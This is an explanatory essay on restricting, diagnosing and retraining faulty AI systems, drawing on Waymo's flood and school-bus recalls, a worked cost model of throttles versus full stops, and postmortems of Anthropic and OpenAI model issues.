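The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. According to its report to NHTSA for recall 26E026, it did this with weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Waymo applied both to all 3,791 vehicles that day. Four days later, its Safety Board reviewed the problem and decided to conduct a recall. The report, which Waymo submitted before it had a final remedy, did not give a cause.

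Cars can stay on the road during a software recall. Waymo's recall report describes a fleet that kept operating within narrower limits, although CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) claims that Waymo pulled all 3,791 vehicles. Waymo did suspend rides in San Antonio, but Government Technology reported that its cars stayed on the roads for testing, with trained specialists on board, while the company reviewed its flood monitoring. Waymo already had some evidence of the danger, because cars carrying passengers had previously got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix.

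Within weeks, the restriction failed to prevent another incident. In May a Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company paused service there, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) recounts. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* also lists Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio among the cities where flooding forced pauses that month. Neither report explains why the restriction did not stop the Atlanta car. It covered only faster roads, at the times and places Waymo considered risky, so a car could still meet a flood on a slower street or one that Waymo had not expected.

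If Waymo makes its cars stop at any sign of water, they will block roads more often. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin blocked traffic at water that human drivers in the next lane crossed easily, according to witnesses in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

Waymo resumed carrying riders in San Antonio in September, nearly five months after the accident. For a few weeks before that, the cars had driven themselves around the city without customers. CultureMap San Antonio reports that Waymo had updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the route, and had changed its alerts to react quickly to heavy rain. Waymo opened the service to everyone in the city on 14 October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026).

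The September updates may have fixed the flooding fault, but Waymo has not publicly confirmed that they completed the recall. In its 11 May letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report. No such report appears to have been public by early December. Waymo did give NHTSA an amended report for its freeway recall, listing the software changes.

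Waymo was still restricting its cars in heavy rain. On 18 November it paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area at around 11 a.m., after cars had stopped in flooded streets and blocked traffic. Before the next storms, it paused at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November because of the forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The recall concerns cars that fail to stop for water on faster roads. A car that correctly stops for water on a city street can still block an ambulance, so these pauses do not prove that the recall remedy is unfinished.

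### What makes a throttle usable

A throttle needs a trigger that the operator can detect in time. Waymo can't check every street for water, so it uses rain and forecasts instead. The November forecast let it act before its cars got stuck, but weather data wouldn't reveal a flood caused by a burst water main. Closed lanes are harder to predict than storms. According to the Vietnamese news report *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, three more cars drove into closed lanes three days after Waymo narrowed its freeway limits on 6 November.

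As with a stop, something outside the faulty model should enforce the limit. Waymo's driving software in San Antonio detected the water and kept going, so an instruction to be more careful would have relied on the same faulty software. If Waymo removes the road from the map, the car has no permitted route into the water. Knight Capital's $2 million account limit was useless because nothing enforced it.

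Someone also has to be responsible for the throttle, with the authority to impose it at night, grant exceptions and explain it to customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a security operations centre, a team that typically works around the clock. They would let software impose some restrictions automatically, because some failures spread too fast to wait for a meeting, and let staff impose others manually when the monitoring misses something. Waymo acted sensibly in this respect in April, when it restricted its cars four days before its Safety Board met.

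Finally, a restriction for a storm can lapse when the streets are dry, but a restriction for a fault in the AI, like an override, should not end automatically. It needs review dates, when the owner should have to decide whether to keep, change or lift it. Otherwise it may last for years after the repair, or someone may lift it hastily because a customer complained. NHTSA's letter to Waymo required a description of the final remedy but set no deadline for it.

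## How much to restrict: weighing safety against lost capability

When Waymo kept its cars off flood-prone roads, people who still had to travel in the rain needed other transport. Throttling an AI removes its good work along with its dangerous errors, and the person or system that replaces it makes errors too. An operator therefore has to compare the AI with its replacement, and the better choice may differ from task to task.

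### No action, a throttle and a full stop

Suppose a robotaxi company provides 100,000 trips a week, 10% of them in rain. Its AI normally causes 1 serious injury per million trips, but a defect adds 20 per million rainy trips. Human drivers cause 5 per million. The company can leave the AI running, hand every trip to human drivers, or hand over only the rainy ones.

| Choice | Injuries on dry trips | Injuries on rainy trips | Expected injuries per week |
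|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Full stop | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Throttle (people drive in rain) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Over a year, that is about 16 injuries with no action, 26 with a full stop and 7 with the throttle. The full stop is the worst choice even though it removes the defect completely, because it gives 90,000 dry trips a week to human drivers, who cause five times as many injuries as the AI.

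The same comparison works for other systems. Let *N* be the number of trips or tasks, *x* the share in dangerous conditions, *a* the AI's ordinary rate of harm, *d* the rate the defect adds, and *h* the replacement's rate:

no action = *N* × (*a* + *xd*)

full stop = *N* × *h*

throttle = *N* × ((1 − *x*) × *a* + *xh*)

A full stop is better than no action only if *d* is greater than (*h* − *a*) / *x*, which in this example is 40 per million rainy trips, twice the assumed rate. The throttle is better than no action whenever *d* is greater than *h* − *a*, which is 4 per million.

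Real throttles miss some dangerous cases. If the company fails to notice the rain on 20% of rainy trips, the AI drives 2,000 trips it shouldn't, and expected harm rises to about 0.17. That is still far less than with no action or a full stop. This throttle would be worse than a full stop only if the defect added more than 184 injuries per million rainy trips.

The company can also make the opposite mistake and send a human driver on a dry day. That adds 4 injuries per million trips, whereas leaving the AI to drive in rain adds 16. The company should therefore use a human driver whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, even though most of those trips may turn out dry.

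### Testing the assumptions

In practice the company would not know that the defect adds 20 injuries per million. If a fleet completes *n* trips without an injury, the highest injury rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3 / *n*. To show that its cars are no more dangerous than human drivers in rain, the company would need 600,000 rainy trips without an injury, which would take 60 weeks. It has to rely on warning signs instead, such as cars that slow for water but don't stop, and estimate how often such events would lead to an injury.

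The company should also use the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the most likely rate. If there is an 80% chance that the defect adds 20 injuries per million and a 20% chance that it adds 200, the average is 56. At that rate, a full stop is better than no action, though it would be worse at a rate of 20. The throttle is still better than both.

Rain could also affect every trip in one week out of ten, instead of 10% of trips each week. The average harm would be the same, but the throttle would require human drivers for 100,000 trips in that one week. A company that had arranged drivers for 10,000 would leave 90,000 riders waiting. Robotaxis can also fail together. Hundreds of Waymo cars halted during San Francisco's power cuts, according to School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications*.

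Rare catastrophes are harder to include in the calculation. Suppose the defect might one day send the whole fleet through red lights and injure 1,000 people. A weekly chance of 1 in 10,000 adds 0.1 expected injuries a week. A chance of 1 in 1,000 adds 1.0, which is more than all the other harm combined. The company couldn't tell from its records which chance was right. Even Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are a short record for judging deaths. School Transportation News gives an American average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for the first nine months of 2025, and at that rate human drivers would have about three fatalities over the same distance.

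The example assumes that everyone still travels when the robotaxis stop. If 40% of riders stayed at home, a full stop would cause 0.30 injuries a week, the same as taking no action. But staying at home can also do harm, for example if someone misses a hospital appointment, and some riders who still travel might drive home drunk.

Human drivers may also do worse than 5 injuries per million, because rain is dangerous for them too and they may be out of practice. If their rate in rain is 10, the throttle leads to 0.19 injuries a week instead of 0.14. Leaving the faulty AI in charge would lead to fewer injuries only if their rate exceeded 21.

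### Why a wider restriction makes sense at first

On the first day, the company may not know that the defect is limited to rain. Suppose it might instead add 50 injuries per million trips in any weather. Restricting only rainy trips would then lead to about 4.6 injuries a week, compared with 0.5 under a full stop. If the defect is limited to rain, a full stop causes only 0.36 more injuries a week than restricting rainy trips.

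The full stop is therefore better if there is at least an 8% chance that the defect affects every trip. Few engineers could confidently put the chance below 8% before examining the logs. Once they can, the company should let the AI drive in dry weather again.

People often defend wide restrictions on the grounds that an operator can lift a restriction but can't reverse a death. This is a good argument when the work can wait. A supplier who is paid a week late may charge a fee, whereas money sent to a fraudster may be gone for good. The argument is weaker for robotaxis, because deaths caused by the replacement drivers are irreversible too. If an AI assigns ambulances and the human dispatchers are badly out of practice, the same argument may favour a narrower restriction.

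### Robotaxi and human crash rates

Waymo's cars appear to be much safer than the average driver, by about the same margin as the AI in the example, but much of the evidence comes from Waymo itself. Its published comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

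Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and excludes freeways. It also raises the human crash rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Its methods come from peer-reviewed papers, and other researchers can check the results against public crash reports.

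The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, also found a large difference when it compared police-reportable crashes in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 4% higher.

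The Austin figure is almost useless because, as Collision Repair Mag reports, it covers only about 555,000 miles. At the overall human rate, drivers would have about two crashes in that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result drastically. Waymo's own comparison covers 21 million miles in Austin and shows 84% fewer injury crashes.

Neither comparison shows how Waymo would do against a sober professional driver in a new car, since the human averages include drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo partly addressed this using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap, but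 drunk driving could still explain some of it.

Robotaxis also drive empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that the car had no passengers in 52.1% of driverless crashes across the industry. A crash involving an empty car can injure fewer people, and Jang calculates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often robotaxi and human crashes cause an injury. The study is a preprint that used a language model to classify crash reports, but the data on empty cars came from a separate field in those reports.

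Empty driving affects how much harm stopping Waymo's cars would do, because people who drive themselves don't need a car to come and collect them. If half their miles were empty, Waymo's cars would be in 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, still 64% below the human benchmark.

Waymo estimated that its cars, driving more than 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. By that estimate, stopping the whole fleet for five weeks would lead to about four more such crashes if average human drivers covered every mile. Other companies can't assume the same about their robotaxis. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other operator published enough mileage.

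### Stop until the cause is known, or keep running?

Some people want an AI stopped until its operator knows the cause of a dangerous fault. Without knowing the cause, the operator can only guess which situations are dangerous. Waymo's restrictions on flooded roads and freeway construction zones, for example, both failed to prevent further incidents. The operator also has an incentive to believe that the fault is narrow. Stopping the AI completely gives the operator a strong reason to find the cause quickly.

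Finding the cause can take a long time, particularly if outsiders have to confirm it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, began looking into Waymo's behaviour around school buses in January 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. If the company in the example stopped its whole fleet for a year instead of only in rain, there would be about 19 more injuries.

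Others would keep a system running if it is safer on average than the people it replaces. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices. Responding to the IIHS study, he told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these technologies by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect robotaxis to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

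Adkins makes a good argument against a full stop. Even with its defect, the AI in the example is safer than people on average, with 3 injuries per million trips compared with their 5. But leaving it alone would still cause twice as many injuries as throttling it. An operator should therefore restrict the AI where it does worse than people, even if it is safer on average.

A full stop is right when the operator has no reliable way to confine the danger and the AI's total harm may exceed that of its replacement. In most other cases, throttling the AI is better than either stopping it or leaving it unrestricted. The two sides may still disagree about where the AI does worse than people and whose safety matters most, as Waymo and a school district did in Austin.

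### Austin's request for a stop during school hours

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. Cameras on Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) buses had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars that school year when the district wrote to the company on 20 November 2025. In one case, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

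Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made deeper changes to its software and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Five of the violations occurred after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place.

Waymo refused to stop operating during those hours. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, told WSMV that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). NHTSA did not order a stop either. On 24 November, Topka asked Waymo on the regulator's behalf whether it had stopped or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

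Waymo believed that an update on 17 November had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo also cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries, but cars that rarely hit pedestrians in general may still be dangerous around school buses. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations and repeated its request.

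The district's figures don't show whether Waymo's cars were better or worse than average around stopped school buses. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to drivers of all kinds, and Waymo accounted for about 0.3% of them. Waymo's cars would be better than average if they made up more than 0.3% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, but nobody appears to have published that share. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Assistant Chief Travis Pickford of the district's police said that about 98% of drivers who received a violation in the first semester did not get a second. Comparing Waymo with those drivers is unfair, because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. But he was right that Waymo's cars were still passing stopped buses after a correction that should have prevented it.

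Human drivers would have made mistakes in place of Waymo's cars too. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles, none of which the NTSB identifies as driverless, also passed the bus, so banning Waymo's cars during school hours would have removed only one of the six.

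Waymo's figures for Austin suggest that each million miles driven by average human drivers instead of its robotaxis would lead to about 2.7 more injury crashes, so the restriction could have increased total injuries. But those crashes would be spread across everyone on Austin's roads, whereas the danger from the defect fell on children getting on and off buses. The children gained little from the robotaxis and had no say in the decision. The district was responsible for them and could reasonably give their safety extra weight.

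A narrower restriction might have addressed most of the district's concern while letting most of the service continue. Waymo could have kept its cars off streets with bus stops when buses were due, much as it later kept them off flood-prone roads. The district could have supplied the timetable. The restriction would have failed on some days because of late buses.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In November NHTSA began investigating whether the company's repair had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete.

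### Incentives to restrict too little or too much

An operator may restrict its AI too little, just as it may pause it too rarely, because other people suffer much of the harm. Suppose the company in the example earns $20 per trip after subtracting the costs it would avoid by not driving, and that a serious injury costs society $5 million, of which the company pays 10%. Handing the rainy trips to people would cost the company $200,000 a week but reduce its expected payments by only $105,000. The company would therefore leave the AI running, even though the throttle would save society $800,000 a week in injury costs. The throttle would be worthwhile to the company only if it had to pay more than 19% of the cost of an injury.

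Small fines have little effect on this. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Austin's schools issued Waymo several citations of $300 each. At that rate, fines for all 24 violations would have totaled $7,200, which the company in the example earns from 360 trips. Waymo also had a reputation to protect, and NHTSA could force a recall.

Liability can also make an operator too cautious. A company may have to pay for injuries its own AI causes, but not for those caused by the drivers who replace it. A full stop would cut the injuries the company in the example is responsible for from 0.30 a week to zero, but raise the total to 0.50. A regulator has a similar incentive, because the press may blame it for a robotaxi crash but not for an ordinary one that a robotaxi would have avoided. Both would decide better if they had to publish an estimate of the harm the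 replacement would cause.

A stop does more harm when customers depend on the service. Some may have sold their cars, and taxi drivers may have left the trade. If the city in the example has only enough drivers left for 30,000 trips a week, a full stop leaves 70,000 trips without a driver. This dependence is a reason to restrict less, but it also benefits the company, because officials will hesitate to demand a stop. The company could pay a taxi firm to keep drivers on call, but it would have to pay every week in case of a fault that might never occur, and a competitor that didn't could charge lower fares.

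## Finding the cause before retraining

While a throttle limits the harm, engineers look for the cause. They usually start with records of the failures, such as videos of a robotaxi driving past stop signs. The videos show only what the car did, and the reason may have nothing to do with the training data. Retraining the model on the videos, with the right response marked, may therefore not fix the problem.

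### One failure, three repairs

Suppose a robotaxi drives past a temporary stop sign beside a building site. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Dust covered the camera, so the sign was only a smudge in the image. The company needs to keep the lens clean. If it trains the model to stop for smudges instead, its cars will stop where there is no sign.
- The training data contained very few temporary signs, which are lower than permanent ones and often lean. The company needs to collect more examples and retrain the model.
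- The car recognised the sign but kept going because its training had penalised delay too heavily. The company needs to reduce the penalty. More pictures of signs won't help, since the car already recognises them.

Another possible cause is that the people who labelled the training images marked temporary signs as advertisements. The map may wrongly give the car right of way, ordinary code may discard any sign below a certain height, or a remote operator may have told the car to go. In a chatbot, the problem may come from the prompt. Several causes can also act together, as OpenAI suspected with GPT-4o.

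Anthropic has twice traced complaints about its Claude models to faults outside the models' learned parameters. Users began reporting worse answers in August 2025, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three infrastructure bugs. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected poorer responses too often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic had identified the causes and deployed a mitigation for each by 12 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Simultaneous faults are hard to separate because users keep complaining after engineers fix the first one.

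In spring 2026, users complained for a month about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026), a blogger's account of the company's findings, lists a changed default setting, a caching bug, and a line in the system prompt that lowered an evaluation score by 3%. Developers who sent requests directly to the model did not have these problems, which is consistent with the model itself being sound. Retraining Claude would have been the wrong repair for these faults, and changing the model during the search could have made them harder to find.

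### Working through a diagnosis

Suppose the invoice agent pays a forged invoice from somebody posing as a regular supplier. Staff should have saved the logs and the exact versions of the model and prompt when they stopped the agent. Engineers also need the invoice file, the output of every tool, and the versions of the code and settings. They have to collect anything missing quickly, because logs expire and an automatic update may replace the faulty version overnight.

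The evidence is more detailed for a robotaxi. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about its cars' behaviour around school buses, requests the software version in each incident and records of any remote assistance. For violations without a crash, it requires video from at least 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after. It also requires a reconstruction showing the car's planned path and the movements it predicted for other road users. Investigators can then tell whether the car failed to detect a bus or detected it and drove on.

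The engineers then try to reproduce the failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the agent may reject the same forgery the next time. If it pays the forgery in 1 run out of 50, engineers need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. They also need many runs to show that a change has helped. Seeing no failures in 20 runs after altering the prompt proves little, because the unaltered agent would do the same two-thirds of the time.

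Once engineers can reproduce the failure, they replay it with one factor changed. They might run the old prompt with the new model, or replace the scanned invoice with a typed copy. If the agent reliably rejects the typed copy, the scanning software is a likely cause. Sometimes a failure occurs only when two conditions are both present, such as a new model and a new prompt, and changing either one prevents it. Engineers then have to test the combinations before deciding which condition to repair.

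Replaying a drive is harder. If the altered car brakes earlier than the real one did, a cyclist in the recording still swerves as though it hadn't. Engineers can simulate a cyclist who responds to the car, but then the result depends on how realistic the simulated cyclist is.

Next, investigators search for similar cases, including ones the system handled correctly. If 40 of the 50 forged invoices that the agent paid were scans, the scanning software looks like the cause, but not if 80% of all invoices are scans. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA therefore asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, as well as how many incidents there were.

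Finally, the engineers write down the rival causes and look for a test on which they disagree. Suppose they think the scanning software and a lack of training examples are equally likely. A failure on another scanned forgery would fit both. A typed forgery is more useful if the agent would reject it with probability 0.9 when the scanning software is at fault, but only 0.2 when examples are missing:

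odds after the test = odds before × (0.9 / 0.2)

If the agent rejects the typed forgery, the probability that the scanning software is at fault rises from 50% to 82%. A second rejection, of an unrelated typed forgery, raises it to 95%. These figures assume that one of the two explanations is right. If the cause is something else, the engineers can become very confident in the wrong answer.

OpenAI used this kind of reasoning to explain why its models kept mentioning goblins. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, quotes the company's argument that an internet trend would "spread more evenly" across ChatGPT. Instead, the "Nerdy" personality mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Bogdanovici considers the argument reasonable but insufficient, because the vocabulary comes from internet culture. Both explanations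 can be true, since the reward signal could have encouraged the use of words the models learned from the internet.

Removing a suspected cause is a stronger test, but the result can mislead if the cause has already had other effects. After OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but they rose again in GPT-5.5, which had never offered that personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* explains that a feedback loop in training had by then spread the habit more widely. OpenAI therefore also removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words.

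### Finding a fault in what the model learned

If the tests point to the model itself, engineers still have to work out what in its training to change. They can look for a shortcut the model learned, for behaviour the training left undetermined, or for the training examples responsible.

A model learns a *shortcut* when it relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not a sound reason for it. Zech and colleagues (2018) studied this in a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A model could tell almost perfectly where an X-ray came from, so it could score well by using that information. The pneumonia model did worse on X-rays from a third hospital system. Training it on more data from the first two would only have reinforced the shortcut.

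Engineers can test for a shortcut by separating the suspected feature from the answer, for example by covering the marks that identify the hospital. If the diagnosis changes, the model was relying on those marks. The test also works on large language models, but only for features somebody has thought of, and a long conversation contains a vast number of features. Asking the model why it gave an answer is a poor substitute because its explanation may leave out what influenced it.

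*Underspecification* means that the training data and standard tests allow several solutions that behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained sets of models that differed only in their random starting values. The models did about equally well on the usual tests, but their results diverged on harder ones. For example, the results of models trained to detect eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

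A failure may therefore disappear after retraining because the new copy happened to learn a different solution. Engineers can check this by training several copies. If only some of them fail, the training data doesn't determine the behaviour, and the engineers need to add examples or constraints that do. Training a current large language model from scratch several times is usually too expensive. Developers can instead repeat the later, cheaper stages of training or use smaller models, but neither shows exactly what another full training run would have produced.

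*Training-data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. Let *f*(*D*) be the probability that a model trained on dataset *D* produces the output. The effect of an example *z* is then

effect of *z* = *f*(*D*) − *f*(*D* without *z*)

Measuring this exactly would require retraining the model for every example. *Influence functions* avoid this by calculating how a tiny change in the weight given to *z* would change the model's parameters and, through them, its output. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) applied an approximate version to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that influence was usually spread over many training passages, so there may be no short list of bad examples to delete.

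Attribution identifies training examples that may have caused the failure, and engineers can test these by retraining a smaller model without them. The estimates may be inaccurate for large models, and developers can rarely afford the full retraining needed to check them. They also predict the effects of small changes to the training data, whereas a repair may remove thousands of examples or replace a reward signal. Attribution also can't identify examples that were never in the data. If a model fails on temporary stop signs because it never encountered one in training, engineers can only infer this from the pattern of its failures.

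### Waymo's school-bus recall

On 17 October 2025 NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses because of a media report about a car in Atlanta, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car had pulled out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus while children were getting off, and turned left past the bus's extended stop arm. Waymo said the car could not see the lights or stop sign, according to aggregoctt's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, a repost of a TechCrunch article.

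Waymo gave a different explanation for a group of incidents in which its cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then moved too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains the company's account, dates the first known case to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events in October and attributed them to a feature meant to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which include school buses.

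The feature had been in earlier versions of the software without causing this problem. But a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

If this is right, training the cars on more pictures of school buses would not have addressed the cause. The cars had recognised the buses well enough to yield to them, but then gave too much weight to getting out of the way. Waymo changed the software so that staying still for a school bus took priority.

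A safety committee approved the repair on 30 October, ahead of the normal release schedule. Waymo tested and gradually installed it between 5 and 17 November, so some of the violations that Austin's school district recorded after 5 November may have involved cars still running the old software. Waymo decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed its report on 10 December. It reported 12 citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

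Even before the repair, this fault may not have been the only one. Austin had counted 19 violations by 20 November, at least seven more than the 12 citations Waymo linked to this fault. Waymo may not have received the others, or connected them to the fault, by the time it filed. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Waymo's explanation can't apply to any that happened before the August release.

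The violations continued after 17 November. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo received a 20th citation after announcing the repair (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*). FOX 7 Austin reports more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The NTSB lists another incident on 14 January, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes one on 25 March.

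The same violation can also have a different cause. In the 12 January incident, a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. Changing how the car weighs its priorities would not correct that human mistake. Waymo could instead train its assistants better, improve the images they receive, or stop the car from accepting a "No" when its own sensors detect an extended stop arm. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

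The cars might also have misread some buses' lights. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that Waymo and the district collected data on different light patterns in a four-hour test with seven buses. Such a test can expose a common failure but will probably miss a rare one. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. A failure that happens in 1 of every 5,000 encounters would have only about a 4% chance of appearing in a test of 200.

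On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. One of the query's aims is to find "the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

The query does not show that Waymo's first diagnosis was wrong, or even that the repair failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair, and the query came almost a year after the repair. Suppose there were 18 incidents in those nine weeks and 20 in the 50 weeks after the repair. Most of the incidents would have happened after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 80%. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA's filing marks the totals as confidential,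 as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

Waymo's reply in The Straits Times, that it has received no citations since March 2026, is also weaker than it sounds, because schools were closed for part of the period and a car receives a citation only if somebody records the violation and issues one. The repair may have corrected the fault Waymo found but left others, or corrected that fault only partly. To tell which, NHTSA needs to know whether the cars in the later incidents still moved because they calculated that they were blocking the bus.

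### Acting without a full explanation

Engineers can sometimes repair a system without knowing exactly why it failed. The company with the invoice agent could permanently require a phone call to the supplier before paying into a new account. That would stop most of the forgeries whether the fault lay in the scanning software, the training data or the reward signal. Waymo could prevent its cars from moving while they detect an extended stop arm, though this would not stop a car whose view of the arm is blocked.

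People may also get hurt while engineers look for a complete explanation. Waymo released its fix less than two months after the first known incident. If it had waited for the NTSB's findings, its cars would have kept driving with a fault that Waymo believed it could already fix. Koopman notes that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars, a precaution that doesn't require a diagnosis.

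A half-understood repair can do harm too. Suppose a fleet makes 3 dangerous errors a day, and a proposed repair has a 60% chance of eliminating them and a 10% chance of adding 10 errors a day elsewhere. Releasing it 30 days earlier would prevent an average of 54 errors and cause an average of 30. The company should release it early if the only alternative is to leave the fleet unrestricted. But if a throttle has already cut the errors to 0.3 a day, early release would prevent only about 5, and the company should keep the throttle on and continue the diagnosis.

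An interim remedy requires less evidence than a final one. The operator needs good reason to believe that the failure is real, a pattern that shows roughly where it happens, and an estimate that the restriction will prevent more harm than it causes. The pattern can be a correlation whose cause is unknown. NHTSA records that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed its construction-zone remedy. Waymo could do this because it knew where the cars were going wrong, even if it did not fully know why.

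Before calling a repair final, engineers should be able to produce the failure by introducing the suspected cause and prevent it by removing that cause. Their explanation should account for when the failures began and why the system handled similar cases correctly. It should also predict the results of tests they have not yet run and leave no large group of failures unexplained.

Waymo's account of the school-bus fault explains why the behaviour appeared after the August release, but doesn't explain the 12 January incident. Until Waymo or NHTSA can explain the other later incidents, there isn't enough public evidence to treat the November 2025 update as the final remedy for cars passing school buses.

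## Retraining on new data without breaking what worked

When engineers trace a fault to what a model learned, they usually have to retrain it on new or corrected data. Preparing the data often takes longer than the training, and the retrained model may fail at things the old one did well.

### From incident to new model

If the robotaxi drove past the temporary stop sign because its training data contained very few such signs, the company first has to collect more examples. It can search its cars' stored recordings within hours, but if the recordings contain too few temporary signs, it has to wait until the cars encounter more.

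Collecting data can be slow even when people can create the examples themselves. In Seapower's *DIU Is Vehicle for Boosting Navy Technology*, Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, says that a drone boat needs hundreds of hours of recordings at sea to learn to steer around a tanker. One boat running 10 hours a day would take 50 days to record 500 hours, while ten boats would take five days.

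Engineers then check where each recording came from, whether the sensors were working and whether the company may use it. They also keep some of the failures out of the training data so they can test the new model on them.

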